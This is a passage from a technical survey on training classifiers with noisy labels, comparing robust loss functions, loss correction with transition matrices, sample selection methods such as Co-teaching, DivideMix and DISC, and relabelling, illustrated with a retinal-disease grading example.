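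Xiong Zhou and co-workers relaxed the symmetry condition itself in 2021. Suppose a photograph receives label k with probability w(k), and class t has the highest probability. A loss is asymmetric if the output with the lowest expected loss,

w(1) × L(1) + w(2) × L(2) + … + w(K) × L(K),

gives class t a probability of one. Symmetric losses meet this condition too. (The name has nothing to do with "asymmetric noise", which is what many papers call class-dependent noise.) An asymmetric loss tolerates even instance-dependent noise, provided that the true class is the most probable label for every photograph.

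The eye matrix violates that condition because "none" is the most frequent label for mild disease. If every mild case had the same label probabilities, an asymmetric loss would train the network to classify mild disease as healthy with complete certainty. Cross-entropy would also rank "none" first, but with enough data it would assign disease a probability of 0.46, which a clinic could still use to refer the patient.

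### Designs from 2025 and 2026

The earlier asymmetric losses were all active, and they worked poorly in active-passive combinations. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Asymmetric Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels*, constructed a passive one from the squared error:

asymmetric squared error = (1/K) × [(a − p)² + sum of the squares of the other probabilities]

With a = 1 this is the ordinary squared error, which, like cross-entropy, favours hedged predictions. With a target above 1, which no probability can reach, the loss keeps pushing predictions strongly towards the recorded class. Wang and colleagues prove exactly when the loss is asymmetric, and their condition simplifies to a being at least one divided by the gap between the two highest label probabilities. With ten classes and 80% symmetric noise, the true label has probability 0.2 and each wrong one 0.089, so a must be at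 least 9.

Joint Asymmetric Loss is a weighted sum of asymmetric squared error and normalised cross-entropy. When 40% of the labels in the affected CIFAR-10 classes were changed to a similar class, the combination reached 79.5% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for normalised cross-entropy alone and 58.1% for asymmetric squared error alone. With 80% symmetric noise, the combination added almost nothing, reaching 65.4% compared with 65.0% for asymmetric squared error alone.

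Lemire Paquin and colleagues make a loss symmetric by subtraction instead of division:

symmetrised loss = L(y) − (1/K) × [L(1) + L(2) + … + L(K)]

Any loss is the sum of a symmetric part and a part that doesn't depend on the label, and this split is unique up to constants. The symmetric part of the squared error is mean absolute error. The symmetric part of cross-entropy is the average of all the scores minus the score of the recorded class. For the eye scores of 2, 1 and 0, it is −1 if the recorded class is "none", 0 if it is "mild" and 1 if it is "moderate or worse".

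This last loss is the multi-class version of the unhinged loss. It is linear in the scores, so every example gets equal weight in training, however well the network already fits it. Mean absolute error limits the harm from wrong labels by giving almost no weight to examples that disagree with the network, whereas the unhinged loss keeps giving full weight to examples that agree with it, most of which have correct labels. The loss has no lower bound as the scores grow, so the vector of scores must be kept to a fixed length.

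A loss called α-MAE mixes the two approaches:

α-MAE = (1 − α) × unhinged loss + α × K × (1 − p)

The loss is symmetric for every value of α, its only parameter. On CIFAR-100 with correct labels, it reached 74.0% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for plain mean absolute error. The factor K probably accounts for some of this gain, since it makes the mean absolute error term 100 times stronger.

Hu and Ma build losses from functions of a single probability. Their first construction, target separation, applies a decreasing function h to the recorded class and subtracts a share of its values for the other classes:

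h(p) − τ/(K − 1) × [sum of h over the other classes' probabilities]

When τ = 1, this equals the symmetrised loss of Lemire Paquin and colleagues up to a constant factor. The two papers appeared a month apart.

Hu and Ma's second construction, binary reduction, compares the recorded class with each other class separately. If the recorded class has probability p and the other class has probability r, the comparison uses p/(p + r), and the loss is the average over all pairs. Hu and Ma suspect that when a network memorises a wrong label, the features it uses also raise the probabilities of unrelated classes. While p is small, even a slight rise in r lowers p/(p + r) sharply, so the pairwise loss penalises this kind of memorisation. This explanation is a conjecture, but on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N the sum of the two constructions did better than either alone. Hu and Ma tested two versions of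 the sum, BEF and BQF. The slope of the base function is an exponential curve in BEF and a quadratic curve in BQF. Both have many more parameters to set than α-MAE.

### Artificial and human noise side by side

The next table gives test accuracy in per cent. All rows except the last come from Hu and Ma, who ran every loss three times in the same set-up. "Class-dependent" means that 40% of the labels in each affected class change to another class. In CIFAR-10N Worst and CIFAR-100N, human annotators got about 40% of the labels wrong.

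| Loss | CIFAR-10, symmetric 40% | CIFAR-10, class-dependent | CIFAR-10N Worst | CIFAR-100, symmetric 40% | CIFAR-100, class-dependent | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 58.1 | 73.6 | 61.8 | 40.0 | 41.8 | 49.7 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 82.3 | 72.8 | 75.3 | 57.5 | 41.9 | 51.6 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 79.4 | 74.0 | 73.7 | 38.8 | 41.6 | 48.5 |
| Active-passive | 85.9 | 78.0 | 79.8 | 58.1 | 42.1 | 55.1 |
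| Active negative | 87.0 | 77.9 | 80.3 | 61.8 | 45.5 | 56.8 |
| Joint Asymmetric | 87.1 | 79.7 | 81.2 | 64.4 | 56.7 | 59.3 |
| BQF | 87.6 | 81.1 | 81.8 | 64.6 | 60.3 | 59.8 |
| α-MAE (separate experiments) | 88.2 | 77.0 | 81.3 | 65.9 | 42.0 | 59.4 |

Robust losses also improve on cross-entropy when the label errors are human, but by less than under synthetic noise. On CIFAR-100, BQF beats cross-entropy by 25 percentage points under symmetric noise and by 10 under human noise at the same rate. For generalised cross-entropy, the gain falls from 17 points to 2. The ranking of the losses changes less than the size of the gains, and the newest losses perform best on both datasets with human label errors.

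Some of the advantage over cross-entropy comes from weak baselines. Lemire Paquin and colleagues followed nearly the same procedure but tuned weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, separately for each loss. With this tuning, cross-entropy reached 69.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, almost 12 points more than in the table. Wang and colleagues report accuracy at the last epoch, and early stopping would also make cross-entropy more competitive.

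The learning-rate schedule can matter more than the choice between recent losses. In experiments with class-dependent noise on CIFAR-100, α-MAE reached 42.0% and cross-entropy 45.5% when the learning rate fell gradually throughout training. When Lemire Paquin and colleagues instead kept the rate constant until 95% of the way through and then cut it tenfold, α-MAE rose to 65.0% and cross-entropy to 49.1%. The unhinged loss gained 22 points from the same change.

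Rankings on large web datasets are less stable. WebVision consists of photographs collected from the web, and researchers usually train on 50 of its classes. Wang and colleagues report accuracies of 66.3% for cross-entropy, 61.8% for generalised cross-entropy and 69.8% for Joint Asymmetric Loss. Hu and Ma report 65.5%, 69.9% and 67.8% for the same three losses, and 72.2% for BEF. Generalised cross-entropy is the worst of the three in the first set of results and the best in the second. On Clothing1M, a million clothing photographs with real label errors, the best new loss in each paper gained only 2.0 to 2.4 points over cross-entropy. Each new loss came first in the paper that introduced it, and a difference of a point or two is a poor reason to choose one over another.

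### The dispute about convex losses

Cross-entropy is convex in the scores, meaning that its curve never rises above a straight line drawn between any two of its points. For a linear classifier, this guarantees that gradient descent will not get stuck at a poor local minimum. Mean absolute error is not convex in the scores when it is computed on softmax outputs. Researchers have argued since 2008 about whether a convex loss can tolerate label noise.

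The argument concerns two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and classifiers that add up weighted inputs to get a score and choose a class by its sign. The margin of an example is its label times its score, so a positive margin means a correct answer. A convex potential is a smooth convex function of the margin that never increases, slopes downwards at zero and approaches zero for large margins. Two-class cross-entropy, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), and the loss behind AdaBoost, e^(−margin), are both convex potentials. AdaBoost is a popular boosting algorithm, which means that it combines many simple rules into a weighted vote, adding one at a time.

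Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters*, proved that minimising any convex potential can fail when labels are noisy. For any such potential and any noise rate between 0 and one half, they construct a small dataset that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. With symmetric noise at that rate, minimising the potential yields a classifier that is right only half the time. Stopping the boosting early or limiting the size of the voting weights does not help.

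The construction needs only three distinct points. In the version given by Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, the label is always +1 and γ is a small positive number:

- one example at (1, 0)
- one at (γ, 5γ)
- two at (γ, −γ)

The classifier's score is v₁ times the first coordinate plus v₂ times the second. Any positive v₁ with v₂ = 0 classifies all four examples correctly. With 10% of the labels flipped and γ = 0.01, minimising two-class cross-entropy gives a v₁ of only about 2.3, because a large v₁ would give flipped copies of the first example a large negative margin and therefore a high loss. This v₁ adds only 0.023 to the scores of the other three examples, which therefore depend mainly on v₂. Raising v₂ increases the second example's score five times as fast as it lowers the scores of the last two, and v₂ rises to about 19. The four scores are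 then 2.3, 0.96, −0.17 and −0.17, so the classifier gets both examples at (γ, −γ) wrong, which is half of the data.

*A more robust boosting algorithm* (Freund, 2009) tested a version with 21 yes-or-no inputs and 10% of labels flipped. Measured against the correct labels, AdaBoost had an error rate of 24.3% and LogitBoost, which uses cross-entropy, 22.6%. Freund's own algorithm, whose non-convex potential gives little weight to examples far on the wrong side of the decision boundary, had an error rate of 0.9%. On a second, less contrived artificial problem, the error rates were 11.5% for AdaBoost, 7.1% for LogitBoost and 4.3% for Freund's algorithm. The theorem describes a worst case, and the harm on other problems can be much smaller.

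Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson answered in 2015 with the unhinged loss, 1 − margin. It is convex, but Long and Servedio's definition excludes it because it falls below zero for large margins. It is also symmetric, since the losses for the two labels add up to 2. As derived above, symmetric noise therefore multiplies the clean risk by 1 − 2η and adds a constant. Van Rooyen and colleagues proved that, if the length of the weight vector is limited, the best linear classifier is the same with and without noise. Lemire Paquin and colleagues extend a related result to many classes. They show that among losses that treat all classes alike and do not increase with the score of the recorded class, only the unhinged loss is both convex and symmetric, up to constants. This is because, in a symmetric loss, the loss for each label is a constant minus the losses for the others. If all of them are convex,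 each is also concave and must therefore be linear.

Long and Servedio replied in *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) that a classifier can perform equally with and without noise because it is bad in both cases. The unhinged loss makes the weight vector point along the average of the inputs, each multiplied by its label. Their example again has only positive labels. A quarter of the data lies at (1, 0), a quarter at (γ, √(1 − γ²)) and half at (γ, −2γ). For γ = 0.05, the average is (0.29, 0.20). The score at (0.05, −0.10) is then slightly negative, so half of the data is misclassified even though every label is correct. This is consistent with the 2015 theorem, which guarantees only that noise will not make the classifier worse. Long and Servedio also acknowledge that the unhinged loss has given reasonable accuracy on natural data.

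Mansour and colleagues blame the linear classifier instead. In the 2010 example, every point has the same probability, 1 − η, of carrying a positive label. A model that output this probability everywhere would classify every point correctly and minimise cross-entropy, but a linear score with no constant term cannot be the same at all three points. Mansour's group proved that the failure also occurs with a wider family of losses that treat the two classes differently. They also constructed a boosting algorithm that trains several kinds of model with the same convex losses. On Long and Servedio's data, it fails with linear classifiers but finds the best possible predictions with decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, at any noise rate below one half.

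The proof assumes that the algorithm is trained on the whole population of examples. Under that assumption, symmetric noise shrinks the majority in each leaf of a decision tree without reversing it. But in a real tree, a few wrong labels could easily reverse the majority in a leaf with six examples.

The theorem therefore applies to convex potentials combined with a linear classifier on fixed inputs. It does not cover deep networks trained end to end, which usually fit the wrong labels too well, whereas Long and Servedio's classifier cannot fit even the correct ones. The theorem is more relevant to a linear classifier trained on the fixed outputs of a pretrained network.

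### Choosing a loss and setting its parameter

Cross-entropy with tuned weight decay and early stopping is a sensible starting point, especially when the noise rate is low. On CIFAR-10N Aggregate, where 9% of labels are wrong, Hu and Ma measured accuracies of 85.1% for cross-entropy, 87.3% for generalised cross-entropy and 90.1% for BEF. A robust loss can reduce accuracy when there is little noise. On CIFAR-100 with correct labels, generalised cross-entropy was seven points worse than cross-entropy.

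With about ten classes and a higher noise rate, generalised cross-entropy is easy to use and has one parameter. For a hundred classes, α-MAE, Joint Asymmetric Loss and BQF are better choices, and plain mean absolute error is a poor one. α-MAE is the simplest of these to tune, but it needs testing with a second learning-rate schedule if most label errors are between similar classes.

Before choosing one of these losses, a developer should look at the estimated transition matrix. If the most frequent label for some true class is wrong, as it is for mild retinopathy, no loss in this section will correct for that. Cross-entropy is then safer, at least until someone corrects the labels or the loss. It is also safer where people act on the predicted probabilities, for example by referring every patient with more than a 10% chance of disease.

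Most papers tune their losses on benchmarks where the true labels are known. When the true labels are unknown, the loss is usually tuned for accuracy on held-out examples with noisy labels. This is valid under symmetric noise because the error rate is itself a symmetric loss, meaning that any class the classifier chooses is wrong for exactly K − 1 of the K possible labels. The parameter value with the highest expected accuracy on noisy labels therefore also has the highest expected accuracy on true labels.

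Differences in accuracy are harder to see when the held-out labels are noisy, though. With ten classes and 40% noise, a gain of one point in true accuracy appears as 0.56 points, while the standard error on 5,000 held-out images is about 0.7 points. That is enough to reject a bad value of q, but not to choose between two good ones, so the test is useful only for comparing three or four widely spaced values, such as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

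The estimated noise rate η provides a second check, because a classifier that always gave the true class would agree with a share 1 − η of the training labels. If specialists have found 9% of the labels wrong and the classifier agrees with 99% of all the training labels, it has memorised at least eight ninths of the errors, and q or α should go up. If it agrees with only 70%, it is underfitting, and q or α should come down or the learning rate should go up. For the asymmetric squared error, the noise rate also gives a lower limit for a. Wang and colleagues found that setting a too high makes the network underfit, particularly under class-dependent noise.

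Parameters tuned on artificial noise do not always transfer well to other kinds of noise. Lemire Paquin and colleagues chose their parameters at 80% symmetric noise and kept them for every other test. This worked well on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, but it may have contributed to the poor result with class-dependent noise on CIFAR-100. Hu and Ma improved BEF's result by 3.3 points by tuning it to class-dependent noise on CIFAR-10. That gain was larger than BEF's lead over Joint Asymmetric Loss in the same test.

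Held-out noisy labels are misleading when the errors follow a pattern. On the eye data, the parameter value that scored best on them would be whichever made the network call the most mild cases healthy. The 400 photographs that specialists regraded to estimate the noise rate can serve as a small trusted test set if they were kept out of training. But they include too few mild cases to compare losses on that class, so specialists would need to regrade more photographs first.

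## Correcting the loss, filtering examples and relabelling them

When the most frequent label for a class is wrong, as it is for mild retinopathy, loss correction can help but a robust loss cannot. Loss correction uses the transition matrix to infer the probable true classes from the recorded labels. Sample selection trains only on examples whose labels look correct, and relabelling replaces the labels that look wrong. The best-known methods date from 2016 to 2023, and much of the newer work builds on them.

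### Backward and forward correction

Suppose graders record 10% of healthy eyes as diseased and 30% of diseased eyes as healthy. The transition matrix T is then:

| True class | Recorded "healthy" | Recorded "disease" |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Disease | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Suppose 10% of photographs of healthy eyes and 70% of photographs of diseased eyes are labelled "disease". A photograph with a 60% chance of showing disease then gets that label with probability 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.46. With unlimited data, a classifier trained with cross-entropy would predict 0.46 and classify the eye as healthy, because 0.46 is below 0.5.

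*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) described two ways to correct for this. Both use the recorded labels and T, and assume that the noise is class-dependent and that T has an inverse.

Backward correction multiplies the losses by the inverse of T. If L(k) is the ordinary loss for label k, the corrected losses are

- for the label "healthy": 1.17 × L(healthy) − 0.17 × L(disease)
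- for the label "disease": 1.5 × L(disease) − 0.5 × L(healthy)

Suppose the network gives a healthy eye probabilities of 0.8 for healthy and 0.2 for disease. The ordinary loss is 0.22 if the eye is labelled healthy and 1.61 if it is labelled diseased, and the corrected losses are −0.01 and 2.30. Graders label 90% of healthy eyes correctly, so the average corrected loss is 0.9 × (−0.01) + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.22, which is the ordinary loss for the true label. The two are also equal for diseased eyes and for any other probabilities the network gives.

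The guarantee holds on average, but the corrected loss can cause problems on single examples. For the label "disease", it falls without limit as the network's predicted probability of disease approaches 1, which encourages memorisation. The weights in the corrected loss also grow when label errors are common. With the three-class eye matrix, the corrected loss for a photograph labelled "mild" is 3.6 × L(mild) − 1.9 × L(none) − 0.7 × L(moderate or worse), so a few labels can have a large effect on training.

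Forward correction changes the predictions instead. The network outputs probabilities for the true classes, T converts them into probabilities for the recorded labels, and cross-entropy compares these with the recorded label. If the network outputs 0.8 for no disease and 0.2 for disease, the label "disease" has a probability of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.22 and a loss of 1.51. For the photograph with a 46% chance of the label "disease", the best output for disease is now its true probability, 0.6. After training, the developer removes T and uses the network's own output.

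Patrini and colleagues proved only that the best classifier under forward correction is the same as when training on true labels. This is a weaker guarantee than backward correction has, but forward correction worked better in most of their tests. In one, they changed 60% of the labels in five CIFAR-10 classes to a similar class, so the most frequent label in those classes was wrong. With the true matrix, forward correction reached 87.6% accuracy and backward correction 74.3%, compared with 53.6% for plain cross-entropy on the changed labels and 90.1% for cross-entropy on the original labels.

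A network can still memorise labels under forward correction. With equal numbers of healthy and diseased eyes and the flip rates above, a network that assigns probability 1 to every true class has an average loss of 0.47, while one that has memorised every recorded label has a loss of 0.21. To prevent this, *Label Noise: Correcting the Forward-Correction* (2023) proposes a lower limit on the training loss, since label noise makes some loss unavoidable.

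### Estimating the transition matrix

The most direct way to estimate T is to compare recorded labels with the specialists' grades on a random sample. But the sample of 400 photographs contains so few mild cases that an estimate of 0.54 in their row of T would have a margin of error of about 0.18.

Anchor points offer a way to estimate T without trusted labels. An anchor point is an example that almost certainly belongs to one class. The procedure has three steps:

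1. Train an ordinary network on the recorded labels.
2. For each class, find the example to which the network gives the highest probability of that label.
3. Use the network's probabilities for that example as the class's row of T.

If a photograph certainly shows disease, its label is "healthy" with probability 0.3 and "disease" with probability 0.7, and these two probabilities are the matrix's row for disease. The procedure needs such an example in every class and a network that estimates label probabilities accurately. A network that has memorised its labels would give those labels probabilities near 1, so the estimated matrix would show almost no noise.

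The estimate is also wrong if the clearest photograph of disease has only an 80% chance of showing it. The estimated row is then 0.42 and 0.58 instead of 0.3 and 0.7. Forward correction with this row multiplies every estimated chance of disease by 1.25, up to a maximum of 100%. An eye with a 40% chance of disease is given a 50% chance, and the classifier raises too many false alarms.

In practice, such errors can cancel most of the benefit. With an estimated matrix, forward correction reached 77.6% accuracy in the CIFAR-10 test above, ten points less than with the true matrix. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 68.4% with the true matrix to 15.9% with an estimated one, slightly below plain cross-entropy. In *Co-teaching*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) changed 45% of each handwritten digit's labels to the next digit, and the result was worse still. Forward correction with an estimated matrix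 classified only 0.24% of test images correctly, far below the 10% expected from guessing. The estimated matrix probably had the wrong digit in place of the true one.

Other methods do not need exact anchor points. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. T-Revision learns an adjustment to the matrix while it trains the classifier. VolMinNet learns the matrix and the classifier together and selects the matrix whose label probabilities span the smallest space. In the two-class example, if the chance of the label "disease" ranged from 0.1 to 0.58 across all photographs, VolMinNet would use those two numbers as the matrix entries, which would again be wrong without anchor points. With three or more classes, a wide enough spread of uncertain examples can determine the matrix without anchor points.

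None of these estimates helps if the noise depends on the example, because a single matrix applies the same mislabelling rates to every example in a class, whether the lesion is faint or obvious.

Forward correction improved accuracy only slightly on real label errors. Patrini and colleagues estimated the matrix T for Clothing1M from 50,000 images with checked labels, and the correction raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.8%. The checked labels helped much more as training data. Training on the checked images alone gave 75.2%, and training with forward correction on the full million images and then continuing on the checked ones gave 80.4%.

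### Sample selection and Co-teaching

Networks usually fit correct labels before wrong ones, so a high loss early in training suggests a wrong label. The small-loss rule trains only on the examples with the lowest losses.

A single network that applies this rule can confirm its own mistakes. If it happens to give a wrong label a low loss, it keeps the example and trains on it. The loss falls further, and the network keeps the example again. Co-teaching tries to break this loop by using two networks with the same design but different random starting weights:

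1. Draw a batch of examples and let each network compute its loss on every one.
2. Let each network choose the share R of the batch with the lowest losses.
3. Train each network on the examples that the other one chose.

At epoch t, the networks use a share R = 1 − τ × min(t/10, 1) of each batch, where τ is normally the noise rate. They start by using nearly every example and after ten epochs drop a share τ of each batch. Co-teaching therefore needs the noise rate as an input, which Han and colleagues assumed was known in their experiments.

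Here is one batch of eight photographs after the tenth epoch, with a noise rate of 25%. Each of the two networks keeps six photographs, without access to the second column.

| Photograph | Label | Loss in A | Loss in B | A keeps it | B keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 0.1 | 0.2 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Correct | 0.2 | 0.1 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Correct | 0.3 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Correct | 0.4 | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
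| 5 | Correct | 0.9 | 0.8 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | Correct | 1.3 | 1.1 | No | Yes |
| 7 | Wrong | 0.7 | 1.9 | Yes | No |
| 8 | Wrong | 2.4 | 2.1 | No | No |

Network A has begun to fit the wrong label on photograph 7. It now trains on B's choice, photographs 1 to 6, so it does not reinforce that mistake. Network B trains on photographs 1 to 5 and 7, which exposes it to one wrong label. In this round B does not train on photograph 6, which is difficult but correctly labelled.

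On CIFAR-10 with 45% of labels changed to the next class, Co-teaching reached 72.6% accuracy, compared with 49.5% for ordinary training. With 20% symmetric noise, Co-teaching reached 82.3%, while forward correction with an estimated matrix reached 84.6%.

Accuracy depends heavily on τ, and the true noise rate isn't necessarily the best value. On digits with 50% symmetric noise, dropping 25% of each batch gave 75.9% accuracy, dropping 50% gave 91.3%, dropping 62.5% gave 98.6% and dropping 75% gave 79.4%. Dropping somewhat more than the noise rate probably helps because the small-loss rule misses some wrong labels, but digits are easy and other data may have fewer examples to spare. *Adaptive Parameter-Free Robust Learning using Latent Bernoulli Variables* (Karakulev, Zachariah and Singh, 2023) avoids the choice by estimating the noise rate from the losses during training and giving less weight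 to examples with high losses. Once the network has memorised everything, all losses are near zero and the weights become equal, so the method also drops examples with low weights before that happens.

Exchanging examples does not help when both networks make the same mistake. If a network has learned the label frequencies in the eye matrix, a mild case has a loss of 0.62 with the wrong label "none" and 1.19 with the correct label "mild". The small-loss rule would keep the wrong labels and discard the correct ones, and a second network would make the same selection.

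### DivideMix

An image with a doubtful label is still useful for training. *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) therefore discards only the label and uses semi-supervised learning, which trains on labelled and unlabelled examples together. Its inputs are the images and their recorded labels, and its main assumption is that correct and wrong labels produce two distinguishable groups of losses.

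DivideMix begins with a warm-up, training two networks on all labels for a few epochs (ten on CIFAR-10). Under class-dependent noise, the networks fit the wrong labels so quickly that most losses approach zero. DivideMix therefore adds a penalty on confident predictions.

**Division.** In each epoch, DivideMix fits a mixture of two bell curves to each network's losses. It estimates the probability w that a label is correct as the probability that its loss belongs to the lower curve. Suppose the lower curve covers 80% of examples and has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, while the upper one has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6. A loss of 0.8 then gives w = 0.80, and a loss of 1.0 gives w = 0.10. Examples with w below 0.5 usually lose their labels. As in Co-teaching, each network trains on the other's division.

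**New labels.** For an example that keeps its label, the training target is w times the label plus 1 − w times the network's own prediction. If the label is "disease", w is 0.8 and the network's predicted probability of disease is 0.45, the target is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.89. DivideMix then sharpens the target by squaring the probabilities and rescaling them, which raises 0.89 to 0.98. For an example without a label, the target is the sharpened average of both networks' predictions on slightly altered copies of the image.

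DivideMix trains on blends of random pairs of images and their targets, a technique called MixUp. It also adds a penalty that pushes the average prediction in each batch towards equal shares for all classes. This penalty stops the networks from assigning everything to one class under heavy noise, but it suits data with balanced classes, and about four fifths of the photographs used for the eye matrix show healthy eyes.

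On CIFAR-10 with nominal symmetric noise of 80%, DivideMix's accuracy averaged 92.9% over the last ten epochs, compared with 26.1% for cross-entropy. With 40% class-dependent noise, the figures were 92.1% and 72.3%. Using two networks added little to the accuracy. When Li, Socher and Hoi let one network divide its own data, its accuracy was 0.2 to 2 points lower than that of a single network trained with a partner. Removing the refinement of kept labels lowered accuracy by about six points under class-dependent noise.

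Relabelling is another way for a network to reinforce its own mistakes, because its wrong guesses become training targets. *Revisiting Interpolation for Noisy Label Correction* (Xu, Niu and colleagues) identifies these false corrections as a severe weakness of relabelling methods.

### DISC

Li, Han and colleagues (2023), in *DISC*, use one network and give each example its own threshold. The network makes predictions for two altered copies of every image, one changed slightly and one strongly. For each copy, the threshold is a running average of the network's highest class probability in past epochs. DISC then sorts the examples:

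- If the recorded label's probability exceeds the threshold on both copies, the example is "clean" and trains with cross-entropy.
- If it does so on only one copy, the example is "hard" and trains with generalised cross-entropy, which limits the harm if the label is wrong.
- If it does so on neither, DISC averages the two predictions. When the top class exceeds a stricter threshold, that class becomes the new label.

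DISC leaves the remaining examples out for that epoch and also trains on MixUp blends of the three groups. In effect, a label normally counts as clean only if it is the network's top prediction and the network is more confident than it used to be. The threshold is therefore lower for an image that is always difficult than for an easy one.

The comparison below, from Li, Han and colleagues, gives test accuracy in per cent under artificial instance-dependent noise:

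| Method | CIFAR-10, 40% | CIFAR-10, 60% | CIFAR-100, 40% | CIFAR-100, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 67.6 | 43.8 | 43.2 | 24.4 |
| Forward correction, estimated matrix | 79.4 | 66.6 | 42.8 | 27.9 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 79.0 | 60.8 | 45.7 | 35.1 |
| Co-teaching | 73.0 | 62.5 | 23.2 | 12.6 |
| DivideMix | 95.1 | 85.5 | 76.1 | 46.7 |
| DISC | 95.9 | 95.1 | 78.4 | 69.6 |

DivideMix and DISC are far ahead, and Co-teaching does worse than plain cross-entropy on CIFAR-100. Some of the lead comes from altering and blending images. On CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, adding MixUp alone to cross-entropy training raised accuracy from 67.6% to 82.7%. The individual thresholds also matter. When Li, Han and colleagues tested only the selection rules on CIFAR-100 with 60% noise, accuracy was 60.1% with individual thresholds, 22.6% with the small-loss rule and 11.2% with the two-part mixture.

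The differences almost disappear on the real label errors of Clothing1M, where DISC scores 73.7% and DivideMix 74.5%. Li, Han and colleagues also acknowledge that DISC can reinforce its own mistakes, because an example with high confidence may be an easy image with a wrong label.

### Early-learning regularisation

Early stopping, which ends training before the network memorises wrong labels, takes the least computation, but it also ends learning from the correct labels. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, instead let training continue and keep the network's predictions close to its earlier ones. They proved why memorisation follows early learning in a simple linear model. As the model fits the correct labels, their effect on training shrinks, and the effect of the wrong labels grows until it dominates.

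The method keeps a target t for each example, which is a running average of the network's past predictions p. It adds a term to the loss:

loss = cross-entropy + λ × ln(1 − [sum over all classes of p × t])

The added term falls as the prediction and the target agree more. Suppose the network gives a healthy eye probabilities of 0.8 for "healthy" and 0.2 for "disease", and the target is 0.9 and 0.1. If the label is wrongly "disease", cross-entropy pushes the score for "healthy" down by 0.8. With λ = 1, the added term pushes it up by 0.49, leaving a net downward push of 0.31. Above a λ of about 1.6, the net push is upward despite the wrong label. If the label is correctly "healthy", the added term with λ = 1 increases the upward push from 0.2 to 0.69, so the network continues to learn from correct labels that it already fits fairly well.

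Liu and colleagues reported 68.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise, compared with 61.8% for generalised cross-entropy and 48.2% for plain cross-entropy. On Clothing1M, the method reached 72.9%, and an extended version with two networks and MixUp reached 74.8%, the same as DivideMix. The basic method needs only one network and no estimate of the noise rate. However, it depends on early predictions being right. If the network learns in the first epochs to classify mild disease as healthy, the targets preserve that error.

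### Relabelling by AI models

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used models that never trained on a dataset to supply labels for it or flag doubtful ones. Such a model is outside the loop in which a network confirms its own mistakes. *Vision Large Language Models Are Good Noise Handlers in Engagement Analysis* (2025) describes several methods that use vision-language models, which process both images and text, as outside teachers. In one of these methods, Machine Vision Therapy, the outside model corrects the predictions of an ordinary image classifier.

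Whether an outside model should replace labels or only filter them depends on its accuracy. If 9% of the labels in a three-class dataset are wrong and an AI model is right 90% of the time, replacing every label with the model's answer would raise the noise rate to 10%. Keeping only the labels with which the model agrees would leave 82% of the examples, with about 0.5% of those mislabelled, provided that the model's mistakes are independent of the graders' and both spread their errors evenly over the wrong classes. The benefit disappears if the model overlooks the same faint lesions as the graders. Combining several models is not a simple solution, because the number of suspected errors then depends on how many models must agree, as in the audit of chatbot preferences.

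Wrong labels can also harm vision-language models when developers adapt them to a new task. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) reviews methods for prompt learning, which adapts such a model by adjusting its prompts. One of them, JoAPR, fits a two-part mixture to the losses and relabels examples, much as DivideMix does. The paper argues that these methods work mostly on the text or the labels and make too little use of the image.

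Researchers have also applied relabelling during training to language models that learn to reason. In this training, the model attempts a problem and receives a reward if its answer matches the recorded one. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) distinguishes wrong recorded answers that the model never produces, which earn no reward and mostly waste the example, from those it does produce, which training reinforces. Performance on correctly and wrongly labelled problems improves at a similar rate early in training and diverges later. The paper's method, Online Label Refinement, uses this early phase to correct labels during training, and it improved reasoning at various noise rates.

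In 2025, Ma and colleagues modified semi-supervised methods such as DivideMix and DISC for medical images. They softened the labels during warm-up, added a regularisation term and set a separate selection threshold for each class. These changes improved results on datasets with real label errors.

### What each method needs

| Method | Noise rate | Clean examples | Extra computation | Balanced classes |
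|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward or backward correction | The whole transition matrix | Needed for a reliable matrix unless there are anchor points | One extra training run if a network estimates the matrix | Not assumed, but rows for rare classes are hard to estimate |
| Co-teaching | Yes | Useful for estimating the noise rate | A second network | One loss cut-off for all classes |
| DivideMix | No | A small set for tuning | A second network and repeated predictions | Assumed by one of its penalties |
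| DISC | No | Useful for tuning | Two copies of each image, but one network | Strong imbalance remains a problem |
| Early stopping | No | Useful for finding the best epoch | None | Rare classes may need longer training |
| Early-learning regularisation | No | Useful for tuning | One stored target per example | Not assumed, but early predictions must be right |
| Relabelling by an outside AI model | No | Needed to measure the model's accuracy | At least one prediction per example by a large model | Accuracy needs checking for each class |

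DISC takes less time per epoch than DivideMix despite its extra copies. Li, Han and colleagues timed an epoch on CIFAR-10 at 78 seconds with DISC and 115 seconds with DivideMix.

If errors are scattered and there are few trusted labels, early-learning regularisation is a good first choice because it adds little to ordinary training. DISC is worth trying if the noise is heavy. If one class usually gets the wrong label, forward correction is the better choice, with a matrix estimated from regraded examples. For the eye data, this would mean paying specialists to regrade enough mild cases to estimate the matrix row for that class, then continuing training on those photographs and using a separate regraded set for testing.

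## Using pretrained features and ignoring the label noise

The methods described so far change the loss, the labels or the choice of training examples. Zhu and colleagues recommend changing none of them. Their recipe has two steps:

1. Take a network that someone has already trained without the noisy labels, and run every image through it once. The numbers it computes just before its final layer are the image's features.
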